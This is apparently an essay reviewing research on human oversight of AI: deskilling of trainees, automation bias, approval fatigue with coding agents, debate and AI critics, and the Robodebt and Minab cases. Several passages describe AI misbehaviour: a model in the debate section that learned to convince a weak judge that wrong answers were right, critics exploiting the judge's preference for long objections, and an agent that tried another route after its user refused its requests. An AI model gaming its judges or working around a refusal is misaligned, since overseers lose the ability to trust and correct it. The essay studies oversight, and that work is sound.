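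There is little direct evidence from trainee doctors. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls never-skilling a risk model and a research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still missing. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors were no worse without the software at the end than at the start. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to assess ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. This suggests that trainees can learn with the software, but with about four people in each group it proves little.

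*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related danger, "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns the AI's mistakes. It cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching how often they were right. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead a student on the case at hand, but to show mis-skilling, researchers would have to find the same mistakes in later cases without the AI.

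Quinn, as well as Ke and colleagues, want students to reach competence without AI before they work with it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, compares the present alarm with the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics. Schools adapted and preserved the core skills. The editorial warns that the comparison may not be reassuring, because AI increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation as well. Still, the history of calculators suggests that schools preserved the skills because they kept teaching them, which is what Quinn proposes.

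### The loss of junior work

Trainees in an experiment always have a task to learn from, but at work AI may remove the task or the job that included it. Some of the more direct evidence comes from Wilmers and colleagues' figures for Anthropic, which are based on the company's own staff records. Juniors' share of technical staff fell by a third, but the company tripled in size, so if its technical staff grew at the same rate, the number of juniors doubled.

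AI is only one possible reason for such a shift. A company growing that fast needs people who can work with little supervision, and a well-known company can hire experienced staff from its rivals. Across the technology industry, higher interest rates and heavy recruitment during the pandemic could also have cut junior hiring, because companies usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Payroll records could help separate these causes. If AI is responsible, junior employment should fall most in occupations where AI can do beginners' tasks, including when occupations are compared within the same company. The fall should also begin only after AI became able to do those tasks. A general slowdown would also reduce junior employment in jobs that AI barely affects.

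Even where the jobs survive, the work can change. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior software developers said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or implementation. They still asked about business rules and system design, which may be the more valuable conversations. The interviews did not measure anyone's skill.

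Studies that measured performance at work have found mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) that customer-support staff learned from an AI assistant. They also cite Autor and colleagues (2026), who found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided after working with an AI drafting tool, while junior ones did not. One explanation is that senior lawyers can recognise what makes a draft good, while junior lawyers can't. If so, people who already have the skill learn the most from AI.

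### From one hour to a whole training

A session of an hour or less can show that AI changes how much people take in when they first meet something new, but not whether those who take in less are learning more slowly or will never learn it. A programmer who is 17 percentage points behind after 35 minutes might catch up with another hour's work, or could fall further behind if later lessons depend on what they missed.

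Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial maths platform for almost three years after ChatGPT appeared and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It compared problems that AI could easily do with ones it could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between these kinds of work may have contributed to the results.

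To find out whether people who learn with AI can become competent overseers, researchers would have to follow trainees during training and after they qualify. They could randomly assign hospitals to train new radiologists in one of three ways. Trainees would use scan-reading software from the first day, read each scan before seeing the software's marks, or work without the software for the first two years. Every year, all of them would read some stored scans unaided and review others in which errors had been deliberately added to the software's marks.

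Such a trial would need at least 390 trainees in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, as in Liu and colleagues' second trial, although about 30 would be enough for an effect as big as Shen and Tamkin's. Researchers would also need to record what trainees actually use. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, in a session far shorter than medical training.

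Radiologists who qualified before the software arrived could take the same tests, to show what standard the trainees should reach. If trainees who had the software from the first day reached that standard a year late, hospitals could lengthen the training. It would be never-skilling if their scores levelled off below the standard while the other groups' scores kept rising.

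## Does judging the work require being able to do it?

Radiologists who never learned to read a scan alone might still oversee the software well if people can catch errors in work they can't do themselves. The argument about lost practice assumes that people can't catch such errors. One way to test that assumption is to compare people who do a task with people who have spent years watching it. The best-known comparison comes from basketball.

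### Players, coaches and novices

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed films of free throws to three groups of ten men: professional players, coaches or sports journalists, and students who had never played. The coaches and journalists watched about eight hours of basketball a week, roughly as long as the players trained. Each film stopped at one of ten points, between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds after the start, and the viewer pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

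| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Despite their years of watching, the coaches and journalists were right about as often as the novices. They answered more often, but more of their answers were wrong. The difference in wrong answers just missed statistical significance.

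The players' lead was largest while the ball was still in the shooter's hand, when the shooter's body was the only clue. By the end of the film everyone could see where the ball was going, and the gap closed. In a second experiment, the researchers stimulated the part of the viewer's brain that controls movement and measured the response in a hand muscle. At the moment of release, the players' muscles responded more strongly to misses than to successful shots, although the only visible difference between the shots was the angle of the shooter's little finger. The other groups' muscle responses showed no such difference.

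The coaches had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier, so they resemble overseers who are out of practice. But there were only five of them, the published scores combine their results with the journalists', and nobody had tested them when they still played. The professionals may also have been unusually good at reading movement before they trained.

Later studies complicate the result. According to *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, several found that players were better than novices only at predicting successful shots. In one, players did worse than novices on their own misses. Overseers mainly need to spot failures, but Aglioti and colleagues' overall scores combine successful shots and misses.

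### From free throws to scans, claims and code

Interactional expertise, which people gain by talking with practitioners, seems much more useful to a caseworker reviewing a benefits decision than to somebody watching a free throw. The caseworker has minutes, works with words and figures, and can look up a rule or ask a colleague, while the person watching the shot has less than a second to judge a movement.

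Reading scans looks more like the basketball task because it depends on perception, but a radiologist's work is largely looking, so the line between doing and watching is less clear. The line is clearer in law and software, where one person writes a contract or a program and another reads it.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is closer to that kind of work. Programmers who had learned without AI were better at finding errors in code afterwards. This suggests that doing the work helps people learn to judge it, but it doesn't suggest that experienced programmers lose their judgement when they stop writing code.

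### Experts and non-experts checking AI

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people who could not have done the work themselves. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. An AI model had written and run the code, and participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results. A note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, they did not consistently spot any of the flaws, and all ten participants missed some of the serious ones.

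Their lack of technical training explains only part of this. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed, although spotting this requires no statistics. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed the omission although marketing was their field. They were generally better at criticising what the AI had written than at noticing what it had left out.

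Virk and Liu then tested a clearer layout on 18 more people. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing error when the account set out the AI's steps one by one, but only four of nine did when it also listed two alternatives for each step. The alternatives were often too technical for participants to assess, though on some other tasks people found more flaws with the alternatives than without them.

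Experts miss many errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 55% of the errors of four points, but only 29% of those of two points.

The experts' 44% can't be meaningfully compared with the marketers' results because the tasks and errors were different. *EduPanel* included no novices, and Virk and Liu tested no data analysts. To measure what expertise adds, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same errors and the same amount of time.

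### Developers who don't read all the code

Many software developers could write the code they oversee. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents at work, 13 of whom had at least seven years' programming experience. Most put effort into planning a task with the agent, rarely watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards.

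They used several shortcuts in that review. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some relied on passing tests, since test results are much quicker to read than code. Others skimmed the agent's summary or the names of the functions it had written. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers.

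One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They read every line and said the code "looked legit", but also admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Mitchell and colleagues argue that anyone who approves an agent's steps has to assess each one as an expert in the task would. Someone who barely knows the language can't do that, however carefully they read.

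Another developer took no shortcuts and approved every line individually because colleagues would base decisions on exactly how the code worked. Even skilled developers found this slow. They could review their own code much faster than an agent's, and they had to review everything again after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

Passing more tests also doesn't mean a developer understands the code better. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on ten experienced developers who built parts of a website with an AI agent. One, who hardly looked at the files, passed 112 of 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding the result. Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

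Tests are a poor substitute for reading the code if the agent can run them while it works. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that a passing score then doesn't show that the agent built what it was asked to build. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed suggested that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But they would then need to know everything the software should do and how it might fail, which is itself a demanding skill.

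The interviews took place in mid-2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, and nobody counted the errors the developers missed. A more recent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), suggests that reading code remains common: 56% of developers said they inspected the agent's changes, while 38% relied on automated tests. However, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. A lack of time, as well as any lack of skill, limits these developers' oversight.

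### How a critic or a debate could help

An AI critic could make the overseer's job easier. Suppose one model recommends refusing a benefit because the claimant's income is too high. A second model checks the same file for faults and reports that the income figure includes a payment the rules exempt, citing the payslip and the rule. The caseworker can then check those two documents instead of searching the whole file.

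Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the first model a chance to reply. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case. The dispute about the claim may narrow to the income figure, and then to whether one payment is exempt, so that the judge has to settle only that last question. Developers can also train the models by rewarding the winner.

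Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A dishonest debater might build an argument so long and complicated that the judge can't find the false step. Both models might also overlook the same fact, in which case the judge never hears about it.

Even in a good debate, the judge has to carry out the final check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are 10% and 20%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. If the person's skill fades and their error rate rises to 50%, the limits become 60% and about 22%. Repeated checks would probably do worse in practice, because a caseworker who misunderstands a rule is likely to misapply it every time.

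### What happened when people judged with AI help

In an early study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse on factual questions. Many participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

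Early AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though they also invented some. In 2024, two studies tested debate. Khan and colleagues found that it helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. When Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate no longer consistently did better than asking the judge directly. Some of the benefit in the Khan study therefore came from passing on evidence. A caseworker usually has the file already, so the Kenton result is more relevant to oversight.

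Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's direct answer was right for three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually right. They scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the AI. They would have scored 75% by accepting all its direct answers.

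Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the AI was wrong. Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those, they had got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. People can evidently catch some errors in fields they know little about by cross-examining the system. In a second experiment, however, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

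A larger experiment gave better results for debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

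Guessing would have given 50%, so the debate raised poor judges to slightly better than chance. The group that read debates also started ten points lower than the group with an adviser and finished only nine points higher. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judges. An office that still had an expert could use such a threshold to decide which cases to pass to that person.

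### Experiments with AI judges

Experiments with AI judges help to explain when a critic is useful, although people may behave differently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony rather than check them. A caseworker who can't check an objection similarly has to decide which model to believe.

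Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right. Training the model to also act as a critic largely prevented this, but only with a limit on the length of the objections. In early runs without the limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long objections. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

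AI critics also miss mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers. In a separate test on published papers, 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged were real. A person using it would have to find the other 40% unaided and work out which of its objections, about one in six, were wrong. Newer models probably do better, but the mistakes they miss may also be harder for a person to find.

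### Which tasks have a quick check

Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends on both the overseer's ability and how easy the errors are to detect. The table sorts tasks by how much of the work a person can check quickly and without relying on the AI that did it.

| What a quick check can settle | Examples | What the overseer needs | What an AI critic adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | A mathematical counterexample; a proof in a formal language | Enough knowledge to see that the check fits the question | Very little |
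| One suspected fault | Most code; a marked bleed on a head scan; the income figure in a benefits claim | The skill to confirm a fault and to find faults that nobody has pointed out | A shorter search, though the critic may miss the same faults |
| Neither | A research plan; a discretionary benefits decision; the choice of a military target | Judgement of the whole case | Arguments on each side, which may be persuasive and wrong |

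When reviewing code, scans and most benefits claims, a less skilled overseer could catch more errors with a good critic than alone, but would still depend on the critic to find omissions. Employers can sometimes make more of the work checkable, for instance by requiring software to cite the document and rule behind each step of a recommendation.

The evidence is weakest for tasks that can't be checked quickly. Researchers need known answers to score an experiment, so they mostly use maths, code and factual questions. Elasky and colleagues say their results may not carry over to work that is harder to verify, such as creative writing or experimental design. Military targeting and discretionary decisions are also hard to verify, and a mistaken but persuasive argument could do great harm there.

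### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested the same people on both doing a task and catching errors in it, before and after a long break from practice. A benefits agency about to introduce decision software could run such an experiment by randomly assigning 270 experienced caseworkers to three groups for two years. One group would keep deciding claims by hand, another would only review the software's recommendations, and the third would move to unrelated work. The second group would show what happens in an ordinary automated office, and the third would show the effect of a complete break.

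Everyone would take two tests at the start and every six months afterwards. In one, they would decide old claims with settled outcomes, without software. In the other, they would review recommendations on similar claims, and some recommendations would contain planted errors, including omissions. Researchers would set the same time limit for everyone and record false alarms as well as errors caught. They would also give everyone a summary of recent rule changes, so that people returning from other work would not fail only because they had missed those changes.

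Each review test would need about 40 planted errors, because with only ten, luck could easily move a person's score by 15 percentage points. With 90 people in each group, the experiment could probably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, if people's first scores predicted their later ones well.

If the reviewers got worse at deciding claims but still caught as many errors as the people working by hand, with no more false alarms, this would show that they could judge work they could no longer do well. If both abilities declined, and declined most in the same people, that would support the argument about lost practice. If only the people doing unrelated work got worse at catching errors, reviewing would seem to be enough practice to maintain that skill.

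In each review test, half of the recommendations could come with objections from an AI critic, some of them false. If the critic made up for lost practice, the reviewers would catch as many errors with it as the people who still decided claims by hand. If they instead accepted more of its false objections than those people did, they would have lost the skill needed to use it.

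## Is lost skill the main problem, or time, attention and authority?

Overseers who still practise the task miss errors too. If they miss nearly as many as people who are out of practice, deskilling is a secondary cause, and an employer who pays only for practice will prevent few of the misses. The other likely causes are automation bias, fatigue, too many decisions in too little time, and a lack of authority to act on doubts.

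### Experts who follow wrong advice

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. Both problems affected experts as well as beginners. Complacency appeared when people had other tasks competing for their attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. It also affected teams, so the two people the AI Act requires to verify a biometric match may both defer to the software.

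A later experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), measured how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a BI-RADS category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

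| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists rated between five and six of the 12 misleading cases correctly, and the inexperienced ones between two and three. The very experienced group therefore resisted more than twice as many errors, but still gave the wrong rating in most of these cases. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it overstated how suspicious an image was.

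These radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the 82% does not measure their unaided performance, and correct suggestions may have raised it. Sánchez also warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. They would have much less reason to suspect a product that was wrong once in a hundred cases, so they might follow a larger share of its errors.

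More recent studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy below baseline. The review adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

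*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. However, the comparison included no planted mistakes, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

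### Approving an agent's actions

Radiologists in an experiment at least have to give a rating, while the user of a programming agent often only has to click "approve". The agent asks for permission before it runs certain commands, some of which could delete files or send private data elsewhere. Most requests are harmless, so users get into the habit of agreeing, which developers call approval fatigue.

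Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently don't agree to everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness when most commands are safe, so Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. Each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session, but fell to about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

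People don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within one session, so deskilling can't explain that drop. Part of it may be a selection effect, since testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, it is worrying that about five in six testers approved the dangerous command while they were fresh. The study doesn't show whether they failed to read it or to understand it.

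Habits also change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code declined over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

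Yu and colleagues think declining scrutiny explains the rise in approval better than justified trust does, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better, and the researchers did not measure code quality. Their strongest evidence is that approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date. If the agents' improvement were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more.

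Skill and care in one kind of checking don't necessarily carry over to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Knowing about a danger evidently doesn't guarantee caution, although people who give agents more freedom may come across more incidents.

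Sometimes even an attentive expert can't make a good decision, because the approval request doesn't contain the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file, and a programmer would have to open the file to know what it does.

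Refusing may not stop the agent either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. That user had the skill and attention to object but may have lacked the authority that meaningful human control requires, because a refusal changes little if the agent can work around it. The study also warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

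### Robodebt

Outside software, a lack of authority can do far more harm than a careless click. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The scheme used a simple calculation rather than AI. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

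The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so the average could be badly misleading. Someone might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The scheme would then treat some of their benefit as a debt unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from several years earlier.

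Officers used to check such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for details. Robodebt shifted much of this work from officers to the people who received the letters. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at 1.73 billion dollars or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

The failure was not caused by officers forgetting how to assess a claim. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer who had warned the head of the department in early 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled against averaging in 2017, but the department did not challenge those rulings in court and continued the practice until late 2019.

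People at several levels therefore recognised the error, but none had the authority to stop the scheme. More practice at assessing claims would have given the department more officers like Taylor, but it could have ignored them too. Green's proposal to require agencies to justify a tool before using it addresses this failure more directly.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The causes are much less certain for the American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths in Minab to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26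 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

If the press reports are right, several conditions failed together. Outdated intelligence is a failure of information, and it would also mean the system failed the tracking condition, because old records can't reliably show whether children are at a target, however well the software performs. So Palantir's statement and the reports about the intelligence could both be true.

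A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people presumably worked on them at once, so we can't tell from this how long anyone spent on the school, but time was probably short. The ignored warnings suggest that somebody's doubts did not change the decision. Either the doubts never reached a person who could stop the strike, or that person dismissed them. It would be automation bias only if the person dismissed them because the system's output seemed more reliable.

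These reports do not list lost skill as a cause. Once somebody knows a building is a school, ruling it out as a target does not take subtle moral judgement. Long reliance on Maven could still have weakened analysts' habit of checking a target against other sources, but nobody has published evidence of this.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. A person who has only outdated intelligence and little time to question it does not have meaningful control, even if they make the final decision.

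### Skill needs time, and time needs skill

An overseer catches an error only by examining the output, recognising the fault and acting on it. In rough terms:

errors caught = share examined × share recognised when examined × share acted on

Suppose a caseworker properly examines half of the software's faulty recommendations, recognises the fault in 80% of those, and gets 90% of the recognised faults corrected. The caseworker then stops 36% of all the faults. Perfect skill would raise this to only 45%, whereas enough time to examine every recommendation properly would raise it to 72%.

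Now suppose the caseworker's skill has faded and they recognise only 20% of the errors they examine. They stop 9% of all errors. Doubling their time raises this to 18%, a gain of nine percentage points, compared with 36 for the skilled caseworker. If the office blocks every override, neither caseworker stops any errors.

The three shares also affect one another. A skilled person examines a case faster, so skill partly makes up for a lack of time. People who have lost skill may stop examining outputs because it no longer seems worth the effort, and people whose objections never change anything may stop looking for faults. So the calculation probably understates how much a failure in one condition damages the others.

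Experiments show that time matters even when people's skill stays the same. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how long people had to consider a case after seeing an AI's prediction. People given more time were less inclined to stay close to the prediction.

On this evidence, lost skill was not the main cause of most documented failures. The radiologists, the code reviewers and the Australian officials still had relevant skills, but other conditions kept them from using those skills well. The clearest exception is the accounting firm whose staff forgot how to calculate depreciation. Lost skill could become a more important cause as people who learned the work by hand retire, because overseers could then recognise a smaller share of faults even if nothing else changes. Even now, the difference between 45.5% and 19.8% in the mammography experiment is too large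 for an employer to ignore.

### Making people think before they agree

One remedy for automation bias is to make people reach their own decision before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people online. Participants chose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it.

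People in the last three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, though they still followed some. Participants liked the more effective designs less. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so overseers who avoid such thinking may benefit least, even though they may need the most help.

Later work with professionals was less encouraging. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked veterinary radiologists to assess X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first seems to have made them more attached to their own answers without making them better at telling good advice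 from bad. Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance to accept correct advice.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer therefore suits work in which a missed error is much worse than a false alarm. It also keeps the overseer doing some of the work unaided. But the overseer must be able to reach a reasonable answer alone, so this approach becomes less useful as skill fades.

### Fewer requests, breaks and separate roles

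The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut approval requests by 84%. Sandboxing works only if somebody has set the boundary correctly, so part of the overseer's job moves to the person who configures the sandbox.

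Another option is for users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they take plans more seriously than individual steps, although many of those rejections may be changes of mind rather than errors caught. The agent also may not follow the plan after the user approves it, though some developers assume it will.

Fewer requests can create the opposite problem. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes people who have too much to verify from people who have too little to do. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue. Limiting how many systems each person supervises might help them. A compliance officer who approves, with little scrutiny, hundreds of transactions that software has already sorted needs more to do, such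 as deciding some cases by hand. The same person can have both problems on the same day, so an employer has to find out which one it is facing before choosing a remedy.

Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of remedies for the overseers of AI agents. The last two columns of the table are an assessment of what each group of remedies can achieve.

| Group | Examples | Condition it mainly helps | Main weakness |
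|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Decide before seeing the AI's answer; choose whether to see it at all; state what evidence would change the decision | Attention | Slows the work, and people dislike it |
| Decision design | Set limits within which the agent needs no approval; review related actions as a batch; automate simple checks | Time and attention | Depends on whoever sets the limits |
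| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times and overrides; plant seeded errors | Reveals failing attention or skill | People may change their behaviour to suit the measure |
| Training and exercises | Work without the AI; learn which errors to expect; recognise one's own fatigue | Competence | Does little if there is no time to use it |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks; shared shifts | Attention | Needs more staff |
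| Role design | Overseers who gain nothing from approval; no targets for output | Authority and motivation | Often needs a second person |

Breaks are among the simplest remedies. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention suggests a break at least every 30 minutes, and the EU's aviation security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. Breaks restore attention but not lost skill, so if a rested overseer still misses errors, the cause may be something other than attention, such as lost skill.

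Separating the overseer from the beneficiary addresses a conflict of interest that breaks do not. An agent's user wants the task finished, and every refusal delays it. A colleague whose pay and deadlines don't depend on the result has less reason to approve a doubtful step. Sterz and colleagues' condition that an overseer have fitting intentions supports this arrangement, but the case for it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on trials. The colleague also knows less about what the user wanted, so separating the roles may lose some information.

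Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, and acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge performance. Monitoring can also mislead managers. In the open-source projects that Yu and colleagues studied, the typical time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became rarer. A manager who assumed the longer times meant more careful review would probably have been wrong, since the submissions may have spent longer in a queue.

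### A trial that varies time and skill

To find out which condition matters most, researchers would have to vary time and skill independently. They could do this by extending the proposed two-year experiment with benefits caseworkers, in which one group keeps deciding claims by hand and the other only reviews recommendations. In the final review test, both groups would have three minutes per claim for half of the claims and unlimited time for the rest.

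The made-up percentages below show the share of planted errors each group might catch, depending on the cause.

| Main cause of missed errors | By hand, three minutes | By hand, no limit | Reviewers, three minutes | Reviewers, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Lost skill | 70% | 75% | 30% | 35% |
| Lack of time and lost skill together | 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% |
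| Automation bias | 30% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

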